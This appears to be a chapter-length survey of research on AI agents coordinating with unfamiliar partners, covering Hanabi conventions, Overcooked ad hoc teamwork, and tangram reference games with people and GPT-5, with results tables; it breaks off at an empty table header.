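The SAD agents had developed private codes. In one mismatched pair, naming a particular colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Other-Play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but it can't remove a rule that stays the same however the colours are shuffled. One Other-Play agent, for example, had learned that any colour hint means "play your fifth card".

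Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and was told nothing about either. Teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent, losing all their lives in 45% of games, and 9.15 with the self-play agent, losing them all in 85%. This self-play agent had averaged about 21 with agents trained identically except for the random starting point. That score was close to the Other-Play agents' cross-play average, so it was a poor guide to how badly the agent would do with people.

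Self-play scores now have little room to improve. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a two-player average of 24.65, with a perfect score in 78% of games. Some deck shuffles make a perfect score impossible. Language models are further behind. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), the best of the 2025 models tested played with copies of themselves and scored about as well as the lower quartile of human players in a set of 80,699 recorded games.

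Agents trained in separate runs of the same method can now also play well together without any special algorithm. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard training method that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. They proved that in an idealised version of this training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point. This policy treats interchangeable options alike, so it contains no arbitrary colour codes. After training, the agent always takes its policy's most probable action instead of choosing randomly, which often recovers the points lost to randomness.

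In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored nearly as well with agents from other training runs as with themselves, and beat all the earlier specialised methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make agents from different runs agree produced very poor play. All the agents in these tests also came from the same training program, so the results don't show that people would understand them.

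### People preferred the partner they could understand

People may not want to play with an agent even when it scores well with them. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-coded rules. They chose these two because, at the time, the Other-Play agent was the best learning agent for playing with strangers and SmartBot was the best rule-based agent in self-play.

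After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each agent. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

The choice of agent made no significant difference to team scores, though with only 29 people this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. The difference in participants' opinions of the agents was much clearer. They preferred SmartBot overall, trusted it more, found it more reliable, and felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better. Opinions were split only on mental effort, and some participants said Other-Play took little effort because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

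Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games, out of a possible 75, were:

| | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

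Players who described themselves as experienced rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that Other-Play assumes its partner was built to play with strangers, whereas human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards.

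### Off-belief learning: start with the literal meaning

One way to make an agent easier to understand is to have it take hints literally at first and add conventions gradually. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a training method that does this. It begins with a fixed policy *π*<sub>0</sub>, usually one that picks moves at random. A level-1 agent then learns a policy *π*<sub>1</sub> on two assumptions:

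1. everyone chose their past moves using *π*<sub>0</sub>;
2. everyone will choose their future moves using *π*<sub>1</sub>.

Under the first assumption, that my partner chose hints at random, hints have only their literal meaning. If we had a convention, "this card is green" might also mean "play this now". But a partner hinting at random would have been as likely to point to a useless card as to a playable one, so I learn only that the card is green. The second assumption, that my partner will act sensibly on what I say, makes it worth spending a token to tell them something useful.

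The method values a position as

*V*<sup>*π*<sub>0</sub>→*π*<sub>1</sub></sup>(*τ<sup>i</sup>*) = E<sub>*τ*∼*B*</sub>[*V*<sup>*π*<sub>1</sub></sup>(*τ*)].

Here *τ<sup>i</sup>* is everything player *i* has seen, and *τ* is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. *B* gives the probability of each such history, assuming everyone has followed *π*<sub>0</sub> so far. *V*<sup>*π*<sub>1</sub></sup>(*τ*) is the expected score from that point if everyone follows *π*<sub>1</sub>. The agent favours the action that leads to the highest value.

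Cat and Dog, the light-bulb game described earlier, comes from this paper and illustrates its method. If Alice turns on the light, a level-1 Bob treats her choice as random, so he learns nothing about the animal. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he declines to guess and earns half a point. Alice can earn 1 point by ending the game or 5 by removing the wall, so she removes the wall.

Both assumptions matter. An agent that expected its partner to play randomly in the future too would never remove the wall. Even after seeing the animal, a random Bob would choose equally often between "cat", "dog" and declining, which earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17 points. That is less than the 5 points Alice would lose by removing the wall, so she would end the game for 1 point instead.

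A level-2 agent assumes that past moves came from a level-1 player instead of a random one. Level-1 players give hints that help their partners, so a level-2 agent that is told a card is green can infer that the card is probably useful. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, it can infer that the partner has seen some reason to avoid it. A level-3 agent interprets past moves as if a level-2 player had made them, and so on.

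In theory, all runs that start from the same *π*<sub>0</sub> and use the same settings will produce the same policy, so they can't end up with different codes. This is because *π*<sub>0</sub> determines what the player should believe about the hidden cards on the last turn, and therefore the best move. Once that move is known, the best move on the turn before is fixed too, and so on back to the start of the game.

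This argument holds only if players take turns. In the corridor, where both walkers choose at once, off-belief learning amounts to ordinary self-play and could settle on either side. Designers could treat one walker as moving first, but then they would have to agree which one.

Hu and colleagues tested their agents with copies of themselves, with agents from other training runs, and with a program that imitated the moves people made on an online board game site.

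| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 averaged nearly 21 points without relying on conventions. Both the colour and the number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. Adding levels raised the score by about 3 points, both in self-play and with the imitator, although the training used no human data.

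### A test with imitated experts

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces AH2AC2, a public benchmark that uses human proxies (models trained to imitate recorded human play). The data came from hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players, and included 101,096 two-player games. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a system that a community of players publishes and teaches.

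The researchers first trained models to predict the human player's next move. These imitation models often failed in unfamiliar positions, and the two-player models scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with themselves. The researchers then continued training with self-play, penalising the models for departing from the imitated choices. Cornelisse and colleagues used a very similar method for simulated cars. The final two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. In games they had not seen in training, their most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, slightly less often than for the original imitation models.

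Researchers who enter the challenge can train on 1,858 recorded two-player games but can't download the proxies. They have to register first, and then get a single run of 1,000 games. These were the initial two-player results:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
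| Best response to many self-play agents | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a penalty for unhuman moves | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 when playing with each other, so off-belief learning came within 2 points of them without any human data. An agent trained as a best response to a model of the full dataset did better than off-belief learning, averaging 22.59. An agent can therefore learn to play well with these players from enough recorded games, but with only 1,858 games, none of the methods in the table beat off-belief learning.

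Other-Play's median score was much higher than its mean, which suggests that many games went well but a large minority ended with very low scores. Under this benchmark's rules, losing the third life reduces the score to zero.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that is much weaker than current models, on only 100 games. Describing the conventions in its prompt nearly doubled its average score, but it still scored zero in at least half of its games. In three-player games, where they did not test off-belief learning, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 14.62. They acknowledge that only games with real people could fully validate the proxies.

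### Measuring what hints leave unsaid

A low score shows that two partners failed to work together, but not whether they misread each other's hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a measure that looks at each card played instead of the final score. They calculate how likely the card was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. The convention gap is the average of these predictions minus the share of cards that actually failed:

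(1/*N*) Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* − (1/*N*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*.

*N* is the number of cards played, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted chance that card *i* fails, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. A positive gap means that players failed less often than expected from the literal information.

In an example from the paper, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. To find the chance of failure, the player counts the copies that remain out of sight:

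| Possible card | Copies out of sight | Playable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | no |

Only three of the eight copies (the red 2 and the two blue 4s) are playable, so the card has a 5/8, or 62.5%, chance of failing. This count assumes there have been no hints about the other cards in the hand. In real games, the calculation has to account for the whole hand together. If people play many such cards and only 5% fail, the gap for those cards is 62.5 − 5 = 57.5 percentage points.

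Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap tends to zero over many games under three conditions. The shuffle must be fair, the player must use only information revealed openly in the game, and the partner's choices must reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond the literal content of the hints. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and tells you its colour meets the last condition, but one who prefers to point to playable cards does not, because the choice of card is then informative.

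If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. The researchers checked the method by simulating partners that met all three conditions. Over about 2 million plays, the gap was −0.01 points.

### People need a partner who hints with a purpose

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. Games between people came from hanab.live. Games between people and AI agents came from an experiment published in 2017, in which 228 people played with three rule-based agents called Full, Intentional and Outer. For games between AI agents, the researchers ran simulations with seven simple rule-based programs. The table gives percentages for the cards played by the person or agent in the first column. The gap is in percentage points and is based on unrounded figures.

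| Player | Partner | Predicted to fail | Actually failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person | AI, all three agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Person | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Person | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Person | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based AI | Rule-based AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People playing with other people were not simply choosing the card with the lowest literal risk. If they had always done so at those same moments, 15.6% of their plays would have failed, about three times as many as actually did.

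The difference between human and AI partners in the first two rows is hard to interpret. The games came from different platforms, and many of the hanab.live players had learned a system that participants in the 2017 experiment may not have known. Comparing the three AI partners is more reliable because the experiment randomly assigned one to each game. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular next action from the person. Outer chooses hints mainly to supply missing information, although it prioritizes playable cards.

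People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but their cards failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Cards that people played right after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with each of the other two. People seem to have treated hints as invitations to play, but Outer's hints often weren't. Two enthusiasts contributed just over half of the human plays, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

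People also sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to. In games between people, the literal odds predicted that 68.5% of these plays would fail, but only 22.3% did. With AI partners, the predicted failure rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%, possibly because these agents tend to point to playable cards, which leaves the other cards less likely than average to be playable.

The rule-based agents had almost no gap when playing with each other because they rarely took risks. In 82% of cases they played a card that was certain to succeed, and for such cards the predicted and actual failure rates are both zero whatever the partner has tried to convey. Other AI agents do have large gaps, as the off-belief agents show when they play with themselves:

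| Off-belief level | Predicted to fail | Actually failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 1 had only a small gap, as expected of an agent trained to take hints literally. Higher levels played cards that looked much riskier, but failed less often than level 1.

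### What the gap leaves out

A bigger gap doesn't mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points when it played its own cards, but 15% of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer had no gap and hardly ever failed, because they played almost only cards that were certain to be playable. Level-5 agents averaged 24.2 points per game, against 18.5 for human pairs on hanab.live, even though the human pairs had the larger gap.

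A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention either. A program that played whatever card its partner pointed to had a gap of up to 15.5 points with a partner that pointed to playable cards, a result that could occur without mutual expectations. An overall gap near zero can also hide a large negative gap on some cards. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was 0.1 points because small positive gaps on the many other cards cancelled out a gap of −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to.

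### Hints that point to a different card

A follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), sorted the plays of people and off-belief agents by situation and found that the two groups share many conventions. The most important one for the agents is to play a card as soon as the partner names its colour. A level-5 agent that knew only the colour would be expected to fail 41% of the time, but it fails 0.8% of the time. In this situation, the gap between expected and actual failure rates is about 40 percentage points for the agents and 41 for people.

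To test how much the agents depend on this convention, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. Their average score fell by only 2 points, because they often played the card a turn later. When they were banned from playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by nearly 6 points.

The agents have hardly learned to use hints that point to one card but are really about another. Human players call one such convention the finesse. The player who gets the hint keeps the hinted card for now and plays another one, from a position in the hand that both players agreed on beforehand. Suppose every pile has reached 1 and my partner tells me that one of my cards is a 3. I can't play the 3 yet. If we have agreed that hints point to cards that are playable or about to be, I can infer that I also hold the missing 2, in the agreed position,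 and should play it first.

People on hanab.live played a card right after a colour hint about a different card in 2.6% of their plays, and their gap on those plays was 61 points. Level-5 agents did this in only 0.3% of their plays, with a gap of 14 points. When no hint had ever pointed to the card, people should have failed about 70% of the time on the literal odds, but they failed less than 6% of the time. The last figure comes from only 193 plays, but a second set of games from the same website showed the same general pattern.

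More levels of reasoning might not help. A player at each level interprets a hint by working out what a player one level below would have meant by it, and players at the lowest level read hints literally. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that such a hierarchy may be unable to express a hint about one card that means "play the other one". People who use the finesse did not have to work it out during play, because they belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. These results therefore describe trained players and may not apply to a family playing Hanabi at home.

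Models trained to imitate people may also miss these conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained such models on the human games and found that the models reproduced the conventions people share with the agents but not the distinctively human ones. If the AH2AC2 proxies have the same weakness, an agent could do well with them and still misunderstand a finesse from a real player.

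## Overcooked: joining a partner one has not met

A Hanabi player can study a published set of conventions before playing with a stranger, but in most shared work the conventions are unwritten and a newcomer has to learn them while working. AI researchers study this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that have used it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

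### Two cooks in a ring

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to the field. The kitchen is a small grid. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tips it into a dish and carries it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a player can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Both players see the whole kitchen, but they can't talk.

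In Coordination Ring, one of the five standard kitchens, a narrow corridor runs round a central counter, and the cooks have to keep travelling between opposite corners. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, but the cooks meet head-on if they choose different directions. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a rule under which two players who try to enter the same square at once both stay where they are, so they can remain stuck until one gives way. This is the corridor problem again, except that each cook can watch the other and turn back.

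Agents that Carroll and colleagues trained by self-play had usually learned to work with traffic flowing in only one direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference. The agents often collided with them and, because they seldom turned back, kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. An agent would wait for the person to serve the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

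### The 2019 experiment

To build an agent that would work better with people, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them in half. They trained a model on each half to predict a person's next move from the current situation. The new agent practiced with one model as its partner and was then tested with the other, the human proxy, which it had not met during training.

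The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match the score of a model that imitated people. The agent that had practised with a model of people did much better, even though that model was so crude that it needed a special rule to stop it walking into walls or partners indefinitely.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did better with people than people had done with each other. These results leave out games where participants did nothing or mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. With the obstructive games included, that agent's advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.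 Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of coordination because those players had a different goal.

### Guessing what kind of partner this is

The usual approach to ad hoc teamwork, a challenge set by Stone and colleagues, starts with a list of partner types, each with a known policy. The agent keeps a belief about which type its partner is, updates that belief after every move, and chooses the action that does best on average given the belief.

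Let *b*(*θ*) be the probability that the partner is of type *θ*, and *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a* | *s*) the probability that this type makes move *a* in situation *s*. When the partner makes that move, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b*′(*θ*) = *b*(*θ*) *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*a* | *s*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *b*(*k*) *π<sub>k</sub>*(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all the types *k* on the list.

Suppose an agent in the ring thinks its partner is equally likely to be a clockwise cook or an anticlockwise cook. Each type goes its usual way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, perhaps to fetch a dish. The pair will deliver 6 soups if the agent commits to the partner's usual direction, none if it commits to the opposite one, and 4 if it keeps standing aside to let the partner pass. At first, committing to either direction yields 3 soups on average, so the agent should stand aside.

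Then the partner goes clockwise. The probability that this is a clockwise cook rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Going clockwise is now worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 soups, so the agent should commit. A second clockwise move would raise the probability to 94%.

Now suppose the partner is neither type and takes whichever way is shorter, which is clockwise half the time. Each clockwise move multiplies the agent's odds that the partner is a clockwise cook by four, and each anticlockwise move divides them by four. The moves seldom cancel out exactly, so after 16 of them there is an 80% chance that the agent will assign at least 94% probability to one type or the other. It will then commit to a direction and expect more than 5 soups. If it matches this partner half the time, it will get about 3, fewer than if it had learned nothing and kept standing aside.

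Bayes' rule only divides probability among the types on the list, so one of them can look almost certain when all of them are wrong. Adding a third type that goes either way with equal probability would solve the problem in this case. If the agent initially considered all three equally likely, it would be about 95% sure of the third after eight moves in each direction.

But designers can't anticipate every partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where that takes many extra moves. An agent that has practised only with people who cook onions spoils the plan. (The person's goal differs slightly from what the scoring rewards, so this is partly an alignment failure.) Carroll and colleagues found a case without this difference in goals when they gave a planning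 program one of their two models of human play and tested it with the other. The program and its partner got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing, partly because the researchers had made both choose their moves without randomness.

### Practising with many partners

Most recent agents do not calculate beliefs explicitly. Their designers give a neural network a memory and train it with many different partners, and it learns to respond to clues in a partner's behaviour. These training partners replace the list of types, so the main question is how to choose them.

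Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without human data. They recorded some games between people, but only to build a human proxy for testing and a rival agent. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different habits, such as different directions round the ring. They saved three versions of each agent: one from before training, one that had reached half its final score, and the finished one. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the frozen partners no longer learned, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

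The unfinished versions turned out to be very important. The table shows average deliveries per game, with and without them in training.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with fully trained partners still met 32 sets of habits, but none of those partners was slow or clumsy. People stand still much more than well-trained agents do, so practice with incompetent partners was probably good preparation for playing with people. Adding more partners helped less. With the proxy, the average rose from 8.4 deliveries with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

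Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other kind, including an agent trained with a model of people as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though the preference was narrow when the alternative was the agent trained with the human model.

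An agent trained for the best average score across partners can still do very badly with a few of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this cooperative incompatibility in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their method measures how well each strategy in the collection cooperates with the others and concentrates training where cooperation fails.

### Practising in many kitchens

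An agent that always works in the same kitchen can learn a fixed routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, prevented this with a program that moves the onions, pots, dishes and serving counters, and can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> layouts. The agent trains across these layouts by ordinary self-play, with no partner other than itself.

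Jha and colleagues first tried training agents on varied layouts in a simple game where two agents have to reach different target squares. With two targets, agents from separate runs scored 0.93 together in a layout they had not trained on, close to the 0.96 a perfectly adaptable partner would get. Agents trained by self-play in that one layout did badly. But when a second pair of targets raised the number of successful ways to play from two to four, the score of the agents trained on varied layouts fell to 0.40, so varying the layout evidently does not remove every arbitrary choice.

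Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in a single Overcooked kitchen scored zero in all 100 new ones. So did agents trained with E3T, a method that makes the practice partner partly random and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves. Agents trained in many kitchens could work in the new ones.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, a larger loop where cooks can pass onions across the middle. The agents trained on varied kitchens had never seen either layout, but they scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained there. E3T agents, also trained there, scored highest.

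The first attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens failed. When Jha and colleagues trained E3T agents across many kitchens, the agents averaged 28 points with one another in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained with varied kitchens alone. The researchers suspected that so much variety at once required a larger network and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, made the combination work by training in two stages. They first trained several agents separately by self-play, each across many kitchens, and saved frozen copies from early, middle and late in training. Then they trained a new agent with these copies as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's next move. Agents trained without this task did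 clearly worse with partners from other training runs.

The first-stage agents show why varied kitchens are not enough. Zhang and colleagues looked at what each agent did when it stood holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of the ring. Although all had practised in a huge number of kitchens, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

In tests with 73 people in the same two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than the five alternatives, which included Fictitious Co-Play and training on varied kitchens alone. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. E3T, the top scorer with people in the earlier experiment, was not among the alternatives, so it is unclear which is the better partner.

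The new agent also does something close to the type inference described above, without being given a list of types. Zhang and colleagues could tell from its network's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and they could tell more reliably as a game went on. The partner's skill also affected the agent's choices. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the farther pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it is more likely to fill the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

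### When to lead

All these methods produce followers, because the best an agent can do with training partners that never adapt is go along with them. But people adapt too, so two followers can end up waiting for each other. A follower may also accept a poor arrangement that its partner would have been willing to change.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to lead when the partner can follow. In an earlier version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues compare the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others. One of them might try a few languages to find out which suits them both, instead of continuing in the one they happened to start with.

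Training has three steps. The first produces self-play agents that each stick to one convention, and groups them by which ones score well together. The second produces agents that can adapt to several of these conventions but not all. In the third, the final agent practises with both kinds. It can't tell at the start of a game which kind it has met, so it learns to test the partner by acting as if they were already using a better convention. If the partner switches to that convention, they both gain. If not, the agent follows the partner's convention.

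Sriraman and colleagues tried this on a repeated matching game, a task in which two agents must meet at the same landmark, and an assembly task in which they divide up the use of tools. The table shows normalised scores when every convention had a different value. "Best rival" is the highest score among the other methods in each case.

| Task | Fixed partner: best rival | Fixed partner: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partner: best rival | ConventionPlay with adaptable partner |
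|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Assembly | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's gains came mainly with adaptable partners and were largest in assembly, where rival agents and their partners often got stuck waiting for each other to commit. When all conventions were worth the same, agents had little reason to lead, and the results were generally closer. Testing the partner takes time. In the matching game, with a partner who would use only the worst convention, ConventionPlay agents held out for three to six rounds before giving in, while most others gave in within three.

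None of these partners was human, and the tasks did not include Overcooked. People might respond differently to an agent that holds out for a better plan. If they can't see what it is trying to achieve, it could look to them like the headstrong self-play agents in the ring.

### Proxies, people and what people say

Carroll and colleagues found that their agents' performance differed less with people than with the proxy. They suggest that people learn an agent's quirks during a game and work around them, which the proxy cannot do. In the smallest kitchen, for example, self-play agents carrying soup always tried to take the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in the way, but people could learn to keep clear. Such adaptation mostly helps the worst agents, because good ones have less to work around. Tests with a proxy can therefore underestimate how well an agent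 will do with people and fail to show how much of the adapting it leaves to them.

The imitation models were also better proxies for people in some kitchens than in others. In Counter Circuit and in a kitchen where a wall separates the cooks, they played much worse than real people, so an agent that does well with them there may just be good at compensating for a weak partner.

Scores also do not reliably predict which agents people prefer. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, people delivered about as much soup with agents that had trained together in a group as with agents trained on a model of people, but they clearly preferred the agents trained on the model. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In Jha and colleagues' experiment, E3T scored highest, but people gave better ratings to agents trained on varied kitchens, which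 also bumped into people least. A version of these agents with some extra practice in the test kitchen was rated significantly better than E3T.

Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents may have lost points by going along with people's inefficient plans. If so, the lower score is not obviously a failure. Someone who would give up a few soups for a less irritating partner cares about more than the score, so an agent that maximises only the score is slightly misaligned with them. Siu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores and preferences in Hanabi.

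Li and colleagues collected ratings from 130 people, who preferred the new agent to the alternatives on several measures. The scores came from pairing the agent with a human proxy and with other AI agents. Both results favour the new method, but because they come from different partners, they don't show that the people who liked the agent also delivered more soup with it.

### Are the kitchens too small?

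The Overcooked kitchens may be too simple to test coordination at all. An agent can do badly with a new partner for two reasons. The partner may follow a different convention, or may merely create a situation the agent never encountered in training, for example by leaving an onion on a counter that the agent's usual partner always keeps clear. The second problem would arise even if there were only one sensible way to cook.

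Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, partly because a planning program, which works out what to do from any position, also did badly with the human proxy. But they noted that much of the program's poor performance seemed to come from planning for a faster partner, which is not a clash of conventions either. They also predicted that self-play might work much better if agents had to handle many kitchens, as Jha and colleagues later found.

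Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly in *OvercookedV2* by adding situations that an unknown partner might create to the agents' training. They concluded that a lack of such practice causes most failures in Overcooked, which makes the game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Strouse and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since performance fell sharply when the clumsy partners were removed, even though 32 independently trained experts remained.

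The objection does not show that conventions are irrelevant in these kitchens, since self-play agents do settle on different directions round the ring. But both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so an agent that has practised in enough unusual situations can notice an oncoming partner and turn round. A clash that would mean failure in the lever game wastes only a few steps here. High scores in Overcooked are therefore better evidence that an agent can recover from surprises than that it can work out an unfamiliar convention.

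Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which practising every situation is not enough. In some, the two cooks must work out how to communicate during the game, and the researchers conclude that this will require new methods that can adapt to a partner while playing.

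## Naming odd shapes: conventions that people and models form, but not together

People often have to work out how to communicate as they talk, and psychologists use the reference game to study how they do it. Two players see the same set of unfamiliar figures, usually in different orders. One player, the director, describes a target figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. Both want the matcher to choose correctly.

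The figures are often tangrams, silhouettes made from a few triangles and other simple shapes. They have no standard names, and one player may see a dancer where the other sees a bird. A first description has to rely on whatever stands out to both players, as in Schelling's questions, but in this game they can learn from mistakes and try again.

### From 54 words to four

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that the two players build a description together. The director proposes one, and the matcher accepts it or helps to repair it, until both accept the result. They try to keep their joint effort low. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who took 54 words and six turns to deal with one figure. They needed 11 words the third time it came up, and four by the sixth.

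In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. Two partners temporarily agree to see an object in a particular way, and a short label like "the dancer" marks the pact. Pacts differ a great deal between pairs. In one of Brennan and Clark's experiments, people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of using the same term for the same everyday object.

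Players might also use fewer words because they are tired or better at the game. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested this with 151 pairs of people. Some tangrams came up in every block of the game and others only once. Descriptions of the repeated tangrams shortened much more than descriptions of the others, so most of the reduction came from having discussed the same figure before.

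### People with GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs. Each pair played five blocks, with each of ten tangrams as the target once per block, and the players swapped roles after each turn. The matcher could not ask questions, but both players saw the target and the matcher's choice afterward. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the 109 human participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person.

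| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
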